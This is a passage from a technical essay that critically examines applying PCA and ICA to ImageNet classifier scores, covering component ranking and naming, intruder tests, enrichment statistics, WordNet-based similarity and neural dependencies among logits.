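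Using tanh assumes that the log density of each hidden quantity s is −log cosh(s) plus a constant. This density has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its kurtosis is positive. *Sparse Code Shrinkage*, by Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Oja, treats positive kurtosis as equivalent, for practical purposes, to sparsity, meaning that the quantity is rarely far from zero.

Sparse axes are not always independent. In the example with four points, the original coordinates are zero half the time, while the independent ones are never zero. After rescaling to unit variance, the average of log cosh is 0.39 for the original coordinates and 0.43 for the independent ones. Lu's rule lowers this average, so it would keep the original, dependent axes. Classifier outputs resemble the original coordinates, with one or a few high values and the rest near zero, so it is safer to describe Lu's components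 as sparse than as independent.

The last term of the update should pull V back to an orthogonal matrix whenever it drifts, but as printed it does not. Suppose V should be a quarter turn in the plane but is scaled up by 1%. The printed term, which ends in Vᵀ, increases the error to 2%, whereas a term ending in V would almost eliminate it. The printed version works as intended only when V is symmetric, which a rotation generally is not. The same formula appears in Lu's master's thesis, *Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2015). A program that followed it literally from a random start would soon lose orthogonality in some directions. Since Lu obtained orderly components, the mistake is probably only in the printed formula, and implementations should use V in place of the final Vᵀ.

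Lu credits the rule to Hyvärinen's 1999 work, including the appendix to the main FastICA paper. Hyvärinen's *Publications by topic* describes FastICA as probably the most widely used ICA algorithm, but Lu did not use it because each iteration needs the whole table. The stochastic rule instead makes one pass over the data to compute the whitening and then works through small batches. But stochastic rules of this kind can be slow, and Hyvärinen and Oja introduced a fixed-point algorithm in *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis* to speed them up. Lu also lists the absence of a learning rate among FastICA's advantages.

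The objection to FastICA is now much weaker, because an ordinary computer can hold all the scores in memory. At four bytes per number, the 1,000 scores for each of 1,281,167 pictures take up 5.1 gigabytes in total, or about 1 gigabyte when reduced to 200 dimensions.

Lu used batches of 500 pictures, which makes about 2,560 updates per pass through the data. The learning rate started at 0.005 and was halved every ten passes. Shrinking the rate reduces the noise from individual batches, but it also eventually stops V from changing, so a stable V may not be the best rotation.

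### Are the scores suitable for ICA?

Before running ICA, Lu computed the kurtosis of every output over all the training pictures, once for softmax probabilities and once for normalised logits. All 1,000 outputs had positive kurtosis in both cases. Sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so if the model x = As holds, the hidden quantities cannot all be Gaussian.

ICA needs more than that, because at most one hidden quantity may be Gaussian. A single spiky quantity that contributed to every score could give all 1,000 outputs positive kurtosis even if the other quantities were Gaussian. The rotation among those others would then be arbitrary. The kurtosis of the finished components would be a better check. Components with kurtosis near zero deserve little trust, since other directions in the space they span might fit just as well. Lu's rule also assumes the same distribution for every component,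 and Lu left other distributions to future research.

### Terriers and vehicles

In Lu's ICA plots of softmax outputs reduced to 200 dimensions, similar classes lay along the axes, whereas with PCA they lay along slanted lines. As with PCA, most classes were near the origin, and using normalised logits spread them out more.

The bar charts of three terriers and three vehicles show the difference most clearly. PCA had spread each class over many components, but under ICA single components dominated, and Lu read these as "dog-ness" and "car-ness". We would expect this change from the four-class example.

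The charts show less about what those components contain. In Lu's thesis, the ICA chart for the terriers has an axis marked from 0 to 0.06. A component's squared loadings sum to one, so a terrier with a loading of 0.06 would account for only 0.4% of that sum, and three would account for about 1%. Nearly all of the component's weight must lie on classes that the chart leaves out. These may well be other dogs, as the name "dog-ness" implies, but data on three terriers isn't enough to establish that. The axis for the vehicles is marked from −0.15 to 0, and three classes at −0.15 would account for about 7% of the sum.

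ICA's clearer axes were no more useful for recognition than PCA's. Lu tested both on 12.9 million pictures from 20,842 ImageNet classes that the network had not been trained on. With 100 components, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 4.6% of the pictures with either PCA or ICA, and for 3.4% with random directions. With 500 components, the figures were 5.2% for both PCA and ICA and 5.0% for random directions. Lu concluded that one can use PCA in practice, since it takes much less computation.

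This result is weak evidence about which method finds better groups, because the test was almost certain to end in a tie. Lu's procedure matched the components to positions in WordNet using canonical correlation analysis, which aligns two sets of vectors and gives the same answer after any reversible linear change to either set. For a given number of dimensions, the ICA components are a reversible linear change of the PCA components, so only a normalisation step before the matching could have produced a difference. ICA's advantage is that its components are easier to interpret, and the evidence for this is the plots.

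### The number of components decides the size of the groups

A single class is sparser than a group of classes, so why should a sparse component represent a group? In a set with equally many pictures of each of 1,000 classes, an ideal component equals 1 for pictures of certain classes and 0 for all others. If it equals 1 for a share p of the pictures, its kurtosis after centring is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

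| Number of classes for which the component equals 1 | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 995 |
| 10 | 95 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 120 (all dog breeds) | 3.5 |
| 211 | 0 |
| 400 | −1.8 |

A component for one breed thus has nearly 300 times the kurtosis of a component for all dogs. Lu's rule doesn't use kurtosis, but minimizes the average of log cosh, which also ranks the single breed ahead of all dogs. At unit variance, this average is about 0.03 for the single breed, 0.30 for all 120 breeds and 0.37 for a Gaussian variable. For a very broad component, such as one that separates 400 classes from the other 600, the average would be higher than a Gaussian's.

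With all the dimensions of such outputs, ICA would therefore come as close as possible to one component per class and would find no groups. Groups can appear when PCA keeps too few dimensions to separate single classes. In the four-class example, both components that PCA kept give dog and cat equal loadings, so every mixture of them does too. No rotation can separate dog from cat, and the sparsest directions left are the two groups. PCA determines which classes are grouped here, and ICA only aligns the axes with those groups.

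This argument is a calculation on idealised outputs, not a published result. Real softmax outputs are less extreme, and logits vary over pictures of every kind. Still, the argument implies that as the number of components grows, a broad dog component should split into smaller ones, perhaps for terriers, spaniels and sled dogs, and eventually into single breeds. This would be easy to test. Lu used 20 dimensions for the bar charts, to make them easier to read, and 200 for the scatter plots, but did not compare the groups found with different numbers. The "dog-ness" component found with 20 dimensions may not appear as a single component with 200.

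Keeping more components also widens the gap between the demixing and mixing matrices. Suppose that ICA keeps all four dimensions of the small example and finds one component per class. After scaling to unit length, the dog component has these loadings:

| | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demixing row | 0.95 | −0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing column | 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The cat score rises with the dog component, so its mixing loading is positive. But isolating what is specific to dogs requires subtracting what they share with cats, which makes the cat score's demixing loading negative. A plot of demixing rows would therefore place the two most similar classes on opposite sides of the origin. This happens because whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, which magnifies weak contrasts such as "dog against cat". The similar classes along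 Lu's axes suggest that this effect did not dominate with 200 dimensions, but a plot of the mixing columns would show how much it distorted the results.

The cut-off adds another uncertainty. If softmax leaves many eigenvalues nearly equal, the choice of which 20 directions to keep is partly accidental, and ICA cannot restore a group that PCA has split between kept and discarded directions. A careful analysis would therefore place the cut-off where the eigenvalues drop clearly, if they do, and report which groups remain when the cut-off changes.

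### Order, sign, scale and repeated runs

Unlike principal components, ICA components have no natural order, since they all have unit variance and can be listed in any order if the columns of A are rearranged to match. The numbers on the axes of Lu's ICA plots are only labels, so "IC-1" is no more important than "IC-4".

The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling a hidden quantity and halving its column in A leaves the scores unchanged. ICA usually fixes the variance of each component at 1, whereas Lu rescales the demixing rows to unit length for the plots. The rescaling makes loadings comparable in size across components, but the components no longer have equal variances.

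The sign of each component is also arbitrary, as in PCA. In the bar charts, the terriers load positively on their dominant component and the vehicles load negatively on theirs, but this difference has no meaning. A list of the classes with the highest loadings on the vehicle component would leave out the vehicles unless the component's sign were reversed first.

Repeated runs may find different components. If the ICA model holds exactly, the measure of non-Gaussianity has two local maxima for each hidden quantity, one for each sign, as Hyvärinen and Oja explain. Runs that start from different random rotations should then find the same components, up to order and sign. But class scores do not satisfy the model exactly, so a run may stop at a rotation that is only locally optimal. The random batches and the shrinking learning rate can add further differences. Lu reports no comparison between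 runs.

To compare runs, one repeats the rotation from several random starts on the same whitened scores, then correlates each component of one run with each component of another over all the photographs. A component is stable if every other run has a component that correlates with it at close to 1, ignoring the sign. If "dog-ness" recurred in every run and some other group did not, the other group would more likely be an accident of the starting rotation. A stable component could still depend on the PCA cut-off, because all the runs share the same reduced space. Checking this requires repeating the PCA step with different numbers of dimensions, and ideally with different halves of the photographs.

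## Ranking the components and giving them names

An analyst first ranks the components to decide which ones to examine. An unsorted list of 1,000 loadings is hard to interpret, so the analyst then ranks the classes within each chosen component by loading. If the top few classes have something in common, it can suggest a name for the component, such as "dog-ness".

### Which components to look at

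PCA orders its components by eigenvalue, which often puts broad contrasts first. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) describes this for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The first PCA component typically separates verbs from nouns, and later ones make finer distinctions, such as between modal verbs and other verbs. ICA doesn't order its components, so the analyst has to choose a measure to rank them by.

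Kurtosis is an obvious measure for ranking the components, and some ICA algorithms return them in order of a similar measure. But it favours narrow components. On the idealised outputs used earlier, the component for a single breed ranked far above the one for all dogs. A component that responded only to one unusual picture in the training set would have a kurtosis of about 1.28 million and would rank first.

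Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, sort components by skewness, which is the average cube of a component's values after scaling to unit variance. Skewness changes sign when the component does, so they also use it to choose the positive end, flipping every component with negative skewness. This usually puts the few extreme values at the positive end. Sorting by skewness favours narrow components too. The idealised component for one class has a skewness of 31.6, compared with 2.4 for the one for all dogs.

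Cheung and Xu (2001) order independent components by how well they rebuild the data. For class scores, one could rank components by the squared length of their mixing columns, which equals the variance each component contributes to all the scores together. In the four-class example, the animal and vehicle components tie because each contributes 1.6 of the total variance of 4. Hyvärinen et al. (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, propose a map instead of a ranking, with components placed close together if their values are still dependent after ICA. A terrier component might therefore end up beside a spaniel component.

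A high rank on any of these measures doesn't mean that people can interpret the component. Musil and Mareček found a more useful predictor of interpretability. They assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest value, positive or negative, and counted the words at each end of each component. The larger an end's share of the vocabulary, the more often a language model tended to pass a test of that end's coherence (a correlation of 0.65). The same count for the 1,000 image classes would take seconds.

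Stability across runs is a less certain guide. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the most and least stable features of a model of molecular structure, matched for how often they were active, and found no difference in interpretability. However, hardly any of the features compared were clearly interpretable.

### Lu's table of top classes

Lu started from four anchor classes (mosque, killer whale, Model T and zebra) instead of using any of these rankings. For each anchor, Lu took the component with the largest value for that class and listed the five classes with the highest loadings on it. The anchor comes first in all eight lists.

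| Anchor | Next four classes with PCA | Next four classes with ICA |
|---|---|---|
| mosque | shoji, trimaran, fire screen, aircraft carrier | barn, planetarium, dome, palace |
| killer whale | beaver, valley, otter, loggerhead | grey whale, dugong, leatherback turtle, sea lion |
| Model T | strawberry, hay, electric locomotive, scoreboard | car wheel, tractor, disk brake, barn |
| zebra | tiger, chickadee, school bus, yellow lady's slipper | tiger, triceratops, prairie chicken, warthog |

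(A shoji is a Japanese paper screen, a loggerhead is a sea turtle, and a yellow lady's slipper is an orchid.)

The ICA lists are more coherent. PCA groups the killer whale with three other animals that live in or near water, but also with valleys, while ICA groups it with four other large sea animals. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists only four classes that are whales, sea cows or sea lions, and the ICA list includes all four.

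The PCA lists may not be random, though. Tigers, school buses and yellow lady's slippers are all yellow or orange, and chickadees and zebras both have black and white markings. A component that combined a colour with a pattern could produce such a list.

The odd members of the ICA lists suggest that the components depend on several kinds of visual evidence. The background may connect barns with old cars and tractors, which often stand in farmyards. Shape better explains why barn also appears in the mosque list, since both are large buildings that people photograph against the sky. In the zebra list, the tiger's stripes and the prairie chicken's barred feathers point to texture. The triceratops has neither, but it resembles the warthog in its heavy build and the horns or tusks on its head.

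Car wheel and disk brake are in the Model T list for another reason. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that a car wheel is part of any vehicle class. A photograph of a Model T usually also shows a car wheel, so both scores can rise even if a car and a wheel look nothing alike. "Vehicles" would be a poor name for this component, because only two of its top five classes are vehicles.

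All these explanations are guesses. To test them, one could paste the Model T onto a city street, or paint over the zebra's stripes, and see how far the component's value falls.

### Weak points of the table

Lu gives no rule for choosing the four anchors. Someone who looked through 200 components and kept the tidiest would produce a similar table. Using the same anchors for both methods makes the comparison fairer, but only if Lu did not choose them by looking at the ICA lists.

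Lu also looked for the largest signed loading rather than the largest absolute loading. Since signs are arbitrary, a component on which zebra has a loading of −0.5 would wrongly rank below one on which it has 0.3. The rule may therefore have passed over the components to which the anchors contribute most.

The table also shows only the positive end of each component. This probably matters more for PCA than for ICA, because PCA components often contrast one group with another. Musil and Mareček found that in about 360 of their 512 ICA components, more than 70% of the words assigned to the component were at the same end.

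Readers also can't see where a group ends without the loadings. Any ranking yields five classes, even if the component represents only one class and the other four have loadings near zero. Ranking by demixing loadings, as Lu does, can also mislead, as with husky and dogsled. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead ranked ImageNet classes by the component's average value over 100 pictures of each class. This method requires labels, but it shows directly which pictures have high values.

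Lu chose the names "dog-ness" and "car-ness" by looking at the bar charts, not this table. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, object that such naming is subjective, even if one averages several people's answers. For example, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), people described one AlexNet unit as "horizontal lines", while an algorithm that compared the unit with labelled pictures chose "crosswalk". Both names may fit the unit's top pictures, but they lead to different predictions for a picture of window blinds.

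### The intruder test

Lu calls the ICA components more interpretable but gives no score for this. Musil and Mareček measured interpretability for word embeddings with the intruder test. A rater sees five words. Four have the most extreme values at one end of a component, and the fifth, the intruder, is picked at random from the top 10% of words at one end of another component. If the four words belong together, the rater should be able to spot the intruder. A rater who guesses is right 20% of the time.

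They trained 512-dimensional embeddings, mostly on news and parliamentary proceedings, and tested both ends of every component, 1,024 ends in all. They gave the test to three people for the original dimensions and for ICA, and also to two language models.

| Share of intruders found | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 31% | – | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
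| GPT-4 | 27% | – | 51% |

Lucky guesses inflate the annotators' scores. If the annotators always succeeded on readable ends and guessed on the rest, their 42% score for ICA would mean that 27% of the ends were readable. Since most components are readable at only one end, roughly half of the ICA components would have a readable end. By the same calculation, 14% of the ends of the original dimensions would be readable.

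Luck affects the language models' scores less. GPT-3.5 was given each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and had to find it at least three times to pass. A model that guessed at random each time would pass only 6% of the questions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also found a clear advantage for ICA, using word distances instead of raters. They divided the intruder's distance from the top words by the top words' distance from one another. This ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method for rotating components. With ICA, it rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000. Stopping a rotation early could therefore make the components harder to interpret, and Lu's rotation might have stopped early because of its shrinking learning rate.

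Both studies concern words, so they support Lu's claim about image classes only indirectly. Running the test on Lu's 200 components would take 400 questions, one for each end of each component. The zebra component's top four classes are zebra, tiger, triceratops and prairie chicken. If the intruder were another living animal, many people would probably pick the triceratops instead.

Testing only the top classes can make a component seem easier to interpret than it is. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave people the intruder test for 56 features of a small language model, using short passages of text drawn from the whole range of each feature's activity. People found 65% of the intruders on average, but 78% when the passages came from the most active part of the range. For Lu's components, one could draw some questions from classes further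 down the ranking, such as places 20 to 30.

Each end also needs more than one question, since a rater who guesses will be right one time in five. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used at least 24 questions per feature and required half of the answers to be right. A rater who guessed would pass that test at most once in a thousand cases. If the test let guessers pass one time in twenty, about 20 of Lu's 400 ends would pass by luck.

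### Could a list of dogs be luck?

The intruder test measures whether a list is coherent, but it doesn't supply a name. One way to test a name is to compare the list with predefined categories. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores each dimension of a word embedding by how much its top or bottom words overlap with each category, and keeps the best match. For image classes, the branches of WordNet could serve as the categories.

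An enrichment test adds a probability to such a match. If K of the N classes belong to a group, a random list of n classes contains exactly k of them with probability

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The result of the test is the sum of P(k) over the observed number and all higher numbers.

To apply this to dogs, one needs to know how many there are. In Hugging Face's list, the breeds run without a gap from Chihuahua, number 151, to Mexican hairless, number 268, which makes 118. (The organisers' own figure of 120 may include wild dogs such as the dingo and the dhole.) The probability that five random classes are all dogs is

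(118 × 117 × 116 × 115 × 114) / (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.000021

or about 2 in 100,000. With 120 breeds it would be 0.000023. Two hundred components have 400 ends, so one would expect 400 × 0.000021, or about 0.008, lists made up entirely of dogs. Broader groups fill lists by luck much more easily:

| Group | Classes | Probability of five out of five | Expected among 400 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
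| Dog breeds | 118 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |
| All animals | 398 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| Everything except animals | 602 | 0.08 | 31 |

Lu's zebra list for ICA is weak evidence for an "animal" component. All five classes are animals, but with zebra in first place, the other four would all be animals by chance about once in 40 lists. The killer whale list is much more striking, because the other four classes would include all three of the killer whale's relatives by chance only about once in 41 million lists.

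Luck is thus not a plausible explanation for a list of five dogs. But the calculation doesn't show that "dog" is the right name, because other names can fit the same list. Of the 1,000 classes, 218 are mammals, and more than half of those are dogs. A component that responded equally to all mammals, perhaps because of their fur, would have five dogs at the top about once in 22 cases. Because ImageNet has so many dog classes, it is easy to name a component "dog-ness" by mistake.

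An analyst who reads the list before choosing the group should also correct for all the groups that could have fitted. If WordNet supplies 800 groups, for example, testing each on 400 ends makes 320,000 tests, so each test needs a probability below 0.00000016 to keep the overall risk of a false match at 5%. Five dogs out of five would fail this standard, but ten out of ten would pass easily, since the probability of that happening by chance is about 4 in 10 billion.

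A random draw is also an unrealistic comparison because it treats the classes as unrelated. If dogs have similar scores, they will have similar loadings on almost any component, including a meaningless one. If the 1,000 classes formed 50 tight blocks, each equally likely to rank highest in a random direction, dogs would fill about 8 of the 400 lists, compared with 0.008 under a random draw. A list of dogs is therefore good evidence that dog scores vary together, but much weaker evidence that ICA has found a special "dog" direction.

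Experiments on the internal features of networks give this objection some support. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked at the pictures with the highest values along random directions in AlexNet and found them as meaningful as the top pictures for single units. Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion using a numerical score, which fell when they rotated the units at random. The right control for Lu's table would be top-five lists from random rotations of the same 200 dimensions. Raters could judge these alongside the ICA lists without knowing which were which.

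### Trying a name on new pictures

A useful name should help people predict which new pictures will have high values. Laina and colleagues used this idea to test groups of ImageNet pictures that networks had formed without labels. Participants saw ten pictures from a group and then chose which of two new pictures belonged to it. In another version, a short description replaced the ten pictures, so the score depended on how good the description was. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions.

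For the groups that matched ImageNet classes least, which came from a method called SeLa, people scored 72% when shown example pictures and 84% when given descriptions that other people had written. Some of these groups consisted of blurred or grainy pictures, and the description "low quality photo" conveyed this better than the examples. An analyst with only a list of class names would have missed such a group. An enrichment test would not detect it either, because WordNet has no branch for blurred pictures, stripes or farmyards.

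People's scores depend heavily on how the wrong picture is chosen. For the SeLa groups that best matched ImageNet classes, people scored 99% when the wrong picture was chosen at random, but only 72% when it came from the most similar other group.

One could test the name "dog-ness" on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which were not used to compute Lu's components. They are labeled, so the test needs no raters. Comparing dogs with wolves, foxes and cats would be more informative than comparing them with teapots, because a component for mammals or furry animals would also separate dogs from teapots. If pictures of wolves have values as high as those of huskies, "dog" is too narrow a name, and if only terriers have high values, it is too broad.

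## Whether the groups follow looks or meaning

A component that groups huskies, terriers and poodles could reflect their similar appearance, the fact that they are all dogs, or both. Naming it "dog-ness" doesn't establish which. Separating the two explanations requires classes that look alike but differ in kind, or classes of the same kind that look different, as well as a measure of kind that doesn't depend on pictures.

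### Distances in WordNet

Lu takes this measure from WordNet, the database that supplied the ImageNet classes. Each entry stands for one sense of a word and is linked through increasingly general entries to "entity". Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) trace some of these paths in *Semantic Depth Matters*. The path from "golden retriever" has 18 levels, including "retriever", "sporting dog", "hunting dog", "dog", "canine", "animal", "living thing" and "whole". The path from "garbage truck" has 12 levels, and the one from "coral reef" has 8.

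Lu's comparison defines the semantic similarity of two classes as 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of links on the shortest path between them in WordNet. Two breeds with the same parent entry are two links apart, so their similarity is 1/3. The lowest entry above both the retriever and the garbage truck is "whole", on the fourth level. The path between them goes up 14 links and down 8, so their similarity is 1/23, or 0.043. For the retriever and the coral reef, the lowest shared entry is "object", one level higher, but the reef is so near the top that the path has only 15 + 5 links and the similarity is 1/21, or 0.048. By this measure, a retriever is slightly more similar to a coral reef than to a garbage truck. Path length is therefore more reliable for closely related classes than for distant ones, partly because WordNet divides animals much more finely than landforms.

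### Lu's four test classes

To measure visual similarity, Lu described each class by a list of its loadings on 200 components of the softmax outputs and computed the cosine between the lists for each pair of classes. The cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table gives the five nearest classes by each measure.

| Class | Nearest by components | Nearest in WordNet |
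|---|---|---|
| Egyptian cat | tabby cat, tiger cat, tiger, lynx, Siamese cat | Persian cat, tiger cat, Siamese cat, tabby cat, cougar |
| soccer ball | rugby ball, croquet ball, racket, tennis ball, football helmet | croquet ball, golf ball, baseball, ping-pong ball, punching bag |
| mushroom | bolete, agaric, stinkhorn, earthstar, hen-of-the-woods | cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli, cauliflower |
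| red wine | wine bottle, beer glass, goblet, measuring cup, wine bottle | eggnog, cup, espresso, menu, meat loaf |

(Lu's table lists wine bottle twice, presumably by mistake.)

The lists for the Egyptian cat share three of their five classes. Those for the soccer ball share only the croquet ball, and those for mushroom and red wine share none. Two random lists of five would share a class about once in 40 cases, so even the soccer ball's single match is more than we would expect by chance.

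A class's neighbours in WordNet depend heavily on which sense of its name is used. The mushroom's neighbours are vegetables because ImageNet uses the entry for mushrooms as food, while WordNet lists boletes and agarics as living fungi. Most people would prefer the network's grouping here. The WordNet list for red wine has a similar problem. It includes "cup" in the sense of a kind of punch and "menu" in the sense of the dishes of a meal, but a photograph of a cup might show a drinking vessel, and one of a menu might show a printed card.

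"Visual similarity" is also too narrow a name for what the components capture. A goblet of red wine looks like a beer glass, but a racket doesn't look like a soccer ball, and a football helmet resembles the ball at most in being round. The sports objects share a setting (grass, players, a crowd) more than a shape.

Another problem with cosines between loadings is that they depend on how many components one keeps. The full matrix of principal components is orthogonal, so with all 1,000 components every pair of classes would have a cosine of 0. In the four-class example, dog and cat have a cosine of 1 on the first two components, but adding the third, "dog against cat", reduces it to 0. Similar classes come out as neighbours only because components like this one are discarded. Multiplying each loading by the square root of its component's eigenvalue would solve this, since the products of two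 classes' loadings would then add up to their covariance. With all four components, dog and cat would then have a cosine of 0.6.

Lu reports that PCA and ICA gave the same neighbours. ICA whitens the data and then rotates it. The rotation leaves cosines unchanged, but whitening changes them by giving more weight to components with small eigenvalues. If Lu used the plain eigenvectors for PCA, the agreement suggests that the 200 largest eigenvalues of the softmax outputs were fairly close to one another. With whitened PCA, the neighbours would be the same whatever the eigenvalues were.

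### Similarity in the last layer's weights

Four classes are too few for a general answer. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 42 networks. Of the networks, 24 were convolutional and 18 were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Without using any pictures, they computed the cosine between the rows of the last layer's W for each pair of classes, then compared the results with WordNet's path similarities.

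The cosine between two classes' rows in the final weight matrix approximates the correlation between their logits. The two would be equal if the penultimate features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, but real features do not meet these conditions. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the cosines would remove the part that all classes share.

The neighbours in ResNet-101 resemble Lu's:

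| Class | Nearest in ResNet-101's weights | Nearest in WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| tiger shark | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver, sturgeon, stingray | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray, stingray, barracouta |
| ski | snowmobile, alp, ski mask, bobsled, snowplow | lighter, pick, remote control, oil filter, pier |
| sleeping bag | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch, bath towel, punching bag | mailbag, backpack, purse, plastic bag, pot |
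| alp | valley, ski, mountain bike, promontory, volcano | volcano, promontory, cliff, seashore, coral reef |

The two lists largely agree for the shark. Related animals usually look alike, so animal classes, including ImageNet's many dogs, can't show whether a network groups by looks or by kinship. Manufactured objects are more informative, and WordNet groups them badly. For example, it puts a ski with a lighter and a remote control, which few people would do.

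Besides looks and meaning, classes can be grouped by shared setting. Skis and alps don't look alike or belong to the same category, but they appear in the same photographs, as scuba divers and sharks do. Shared setting could count as a form of meaning, because people regard a ski and a mountain as related, but WordNet's hierarchy doesn't record that relation.

Over all pairs of classes, the agreement with WordNet was positive but weak. Filus and Domańska measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.08 for MobileViT-small, a network designed for phones, to 0.375 for VGG-19, with ResNet-50 at 0.27. More accurate networks did not consistently agree better with WordNet. Among the convolutional networks, agreement fell slightly as accuracy rose, and the two old VGG networks had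 the highest values. The low values are partly due to WordNet itself, given how it places skis. They also depend on how distance is measured. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports a high correlation with WordNet for ResNet-50 when the distances are between the classes' average features.

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski examined the strongest links in eight networks they had trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One network linked coral reefs to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them. To find out why, the researchers looked for the pictures of each class whose features best and worst matched the other class's weights. The worst matches were a reef seen from far away and a fish photographed out of water, which suggests that the link depends on the shared underwater scene. The same network linked coral reefs to boletes, probably because both grow in clumps. Another linked the toucan to the green mamba,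 a snake, which the researchers attributed to green markings and similar surroundings.

They also computed the depth in WordNet of the most specific category that contains both linked classes. The average was between 7 and 8 for most networks and clustering methods, compared with 8 to 9 for links chosen by WordNet similarity. Level 7 is "animal" on the retriever's path, and level 8 is "wheeled vehicle" on the garbage truck's. Differences between the networks are weak evidence, because the published table has identical values for ResNet-152 and a vision transformer under every clustering method, perhaps because of a copying error.

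The agreement with WordNet appears early in training. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) followed six networks for 400 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. Agreement rose most in roughly the first 25 epochs and then fell slightly, while accuracy rose most over the first 50 to 100. Filus and Żarski suggest that the networks later learned relations that WordNet lacks, or pushed similar classes apart, which would reduce confusion between them.

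### One class as a mixture of a few others

A cosine compares two classes at a time, but a class can also depend on several others together. In *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (CVPR 2023), Feng, Zheng and colleagues found that one class's logit is often close to a weighted sum of three or four others. They called this a neural dependency.

To find the weights for class i, they chose the coefficients θⱼ of the other 999 classes to minimise

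average of (yᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼyⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first term is the squared prediction error, averaged over the pictures. The second is the lasso penalty, which adds to the total for every nonzero coefficient and so sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A class stays out of the sum when the average product of its logit and the prediction error is smaller than λ/2, so a larger λ leaves fewer classes.

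Expanding the square shows that the first term depends only on the average products of pairs of logits. These form the logit covariance matrix, except that Feng and colleagues did not subtract the class averages first. Without the penalty, the error is small if class i has a sizeable loading on a component whose eigenvalue is close to zero. Such a component is a weighted sum of logits that is nearly zero for every picture, so setting it to zero and solving for yᵢ approximates yᵢ from the other logits. The dependencies are therefore in the last components, which are discarded when an analyst keeps only the first 200.

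Exact dependencies among logits are unavoidable in some networks. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 logits from 512 features and a bias, so 513 logits are generally enough to calculate the rest. This does not explain why three or four are nearly enough.

For the great white egret (listed as "egretta albus") in ResNet-50, the solution was

egret ≈ 0.573 ostrich + 0.363 blue heron + 0.314 spoonbill + 0.026 white stork

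After Feng and colleagues replaced the egret's logit with this sum, ResNet-50 still recognised 92% of the egret pictures. Accuracy on all of ImageNet's validation pictures also stayed at 64.9%, but this is weaker evidence, because only 50 of the 50,000 pictures show egrets and getting them all wrong would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The unchanged accuracy does rule out an egret score so high that ResNet-50 labels many other birds as egrets.

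The substitution worked less well elsewhere. For jellyfish in ResNet-18, total accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 60.9%, but accuracy on the jellyfish pictures fell from 84% to 72%. The typical error in the predicted logit ranged from 7% for the egret to 30% in the worst of the six published examples.

Some of the mixtures look odd. In a vision transformer, the komondor was a mixture of Tibetan terrier (0.408), swab (0.308) and otterhound (0.307). This one makes visual sense, because a komondor is a dog with a long, white, corded coat, and ImageNet's "swab" is a mop. A stranger case involves two separately trained networks. The sum that best predicted ResNet-50's hamster logit from the logits of Swin-T, another transformer, was

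hamster ≈ 3.395 broccoli + 0.442 corn + 0.154 guinea pig

(These values come from the paper's figure, although its text gives 3.395 for all three classes.) With this sum, accuracy on the hamster pictures fell from 100% to 94%.

Dependencies show which scores are redundant, not which classes are similar in looks or meaning. The link between hamster and broccoli, for example, doesn't show that Swin-T treats them as similar. Feng and colleagues allowed no constant term in the sum, so a class whose logit hardly changes from picture to picture can enter just to supply one. Coefficients also depend on the scale of each logit. And a small coefficient doesn't mean that two classes are unlike. The white stork gets only 0.026, perhaps because the heron and the spoonbill already provide most of what it could add.

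The odd links don't seem to be necessary for recognition. Feng and colleagues picked one link in each of four networks and trained the networks further with a penalty on it. The coefficients dropped almost to zero, and accuracy rose by 0.02 to 0.85 percentage points. In ResNet-50 the gain was 0.29 points, about as large as the variation between training runs.

A further experiment shows that a network's scores for known classes can help identify new ones. Feng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 900 classes, froze it, and learned each of the other 100 classes as a weighted sum of the 900 logits, using 500 labelled pictures per class. When the choice was limited to the 100 new classes, this network classified 71.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 68.9% for a network trained on all 1,000 classes in the usual way. The paper's 2022 preprint gave 48.9% and 36.9%, so the size of the advantage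 is uncertain.

### Human judgments of similarity

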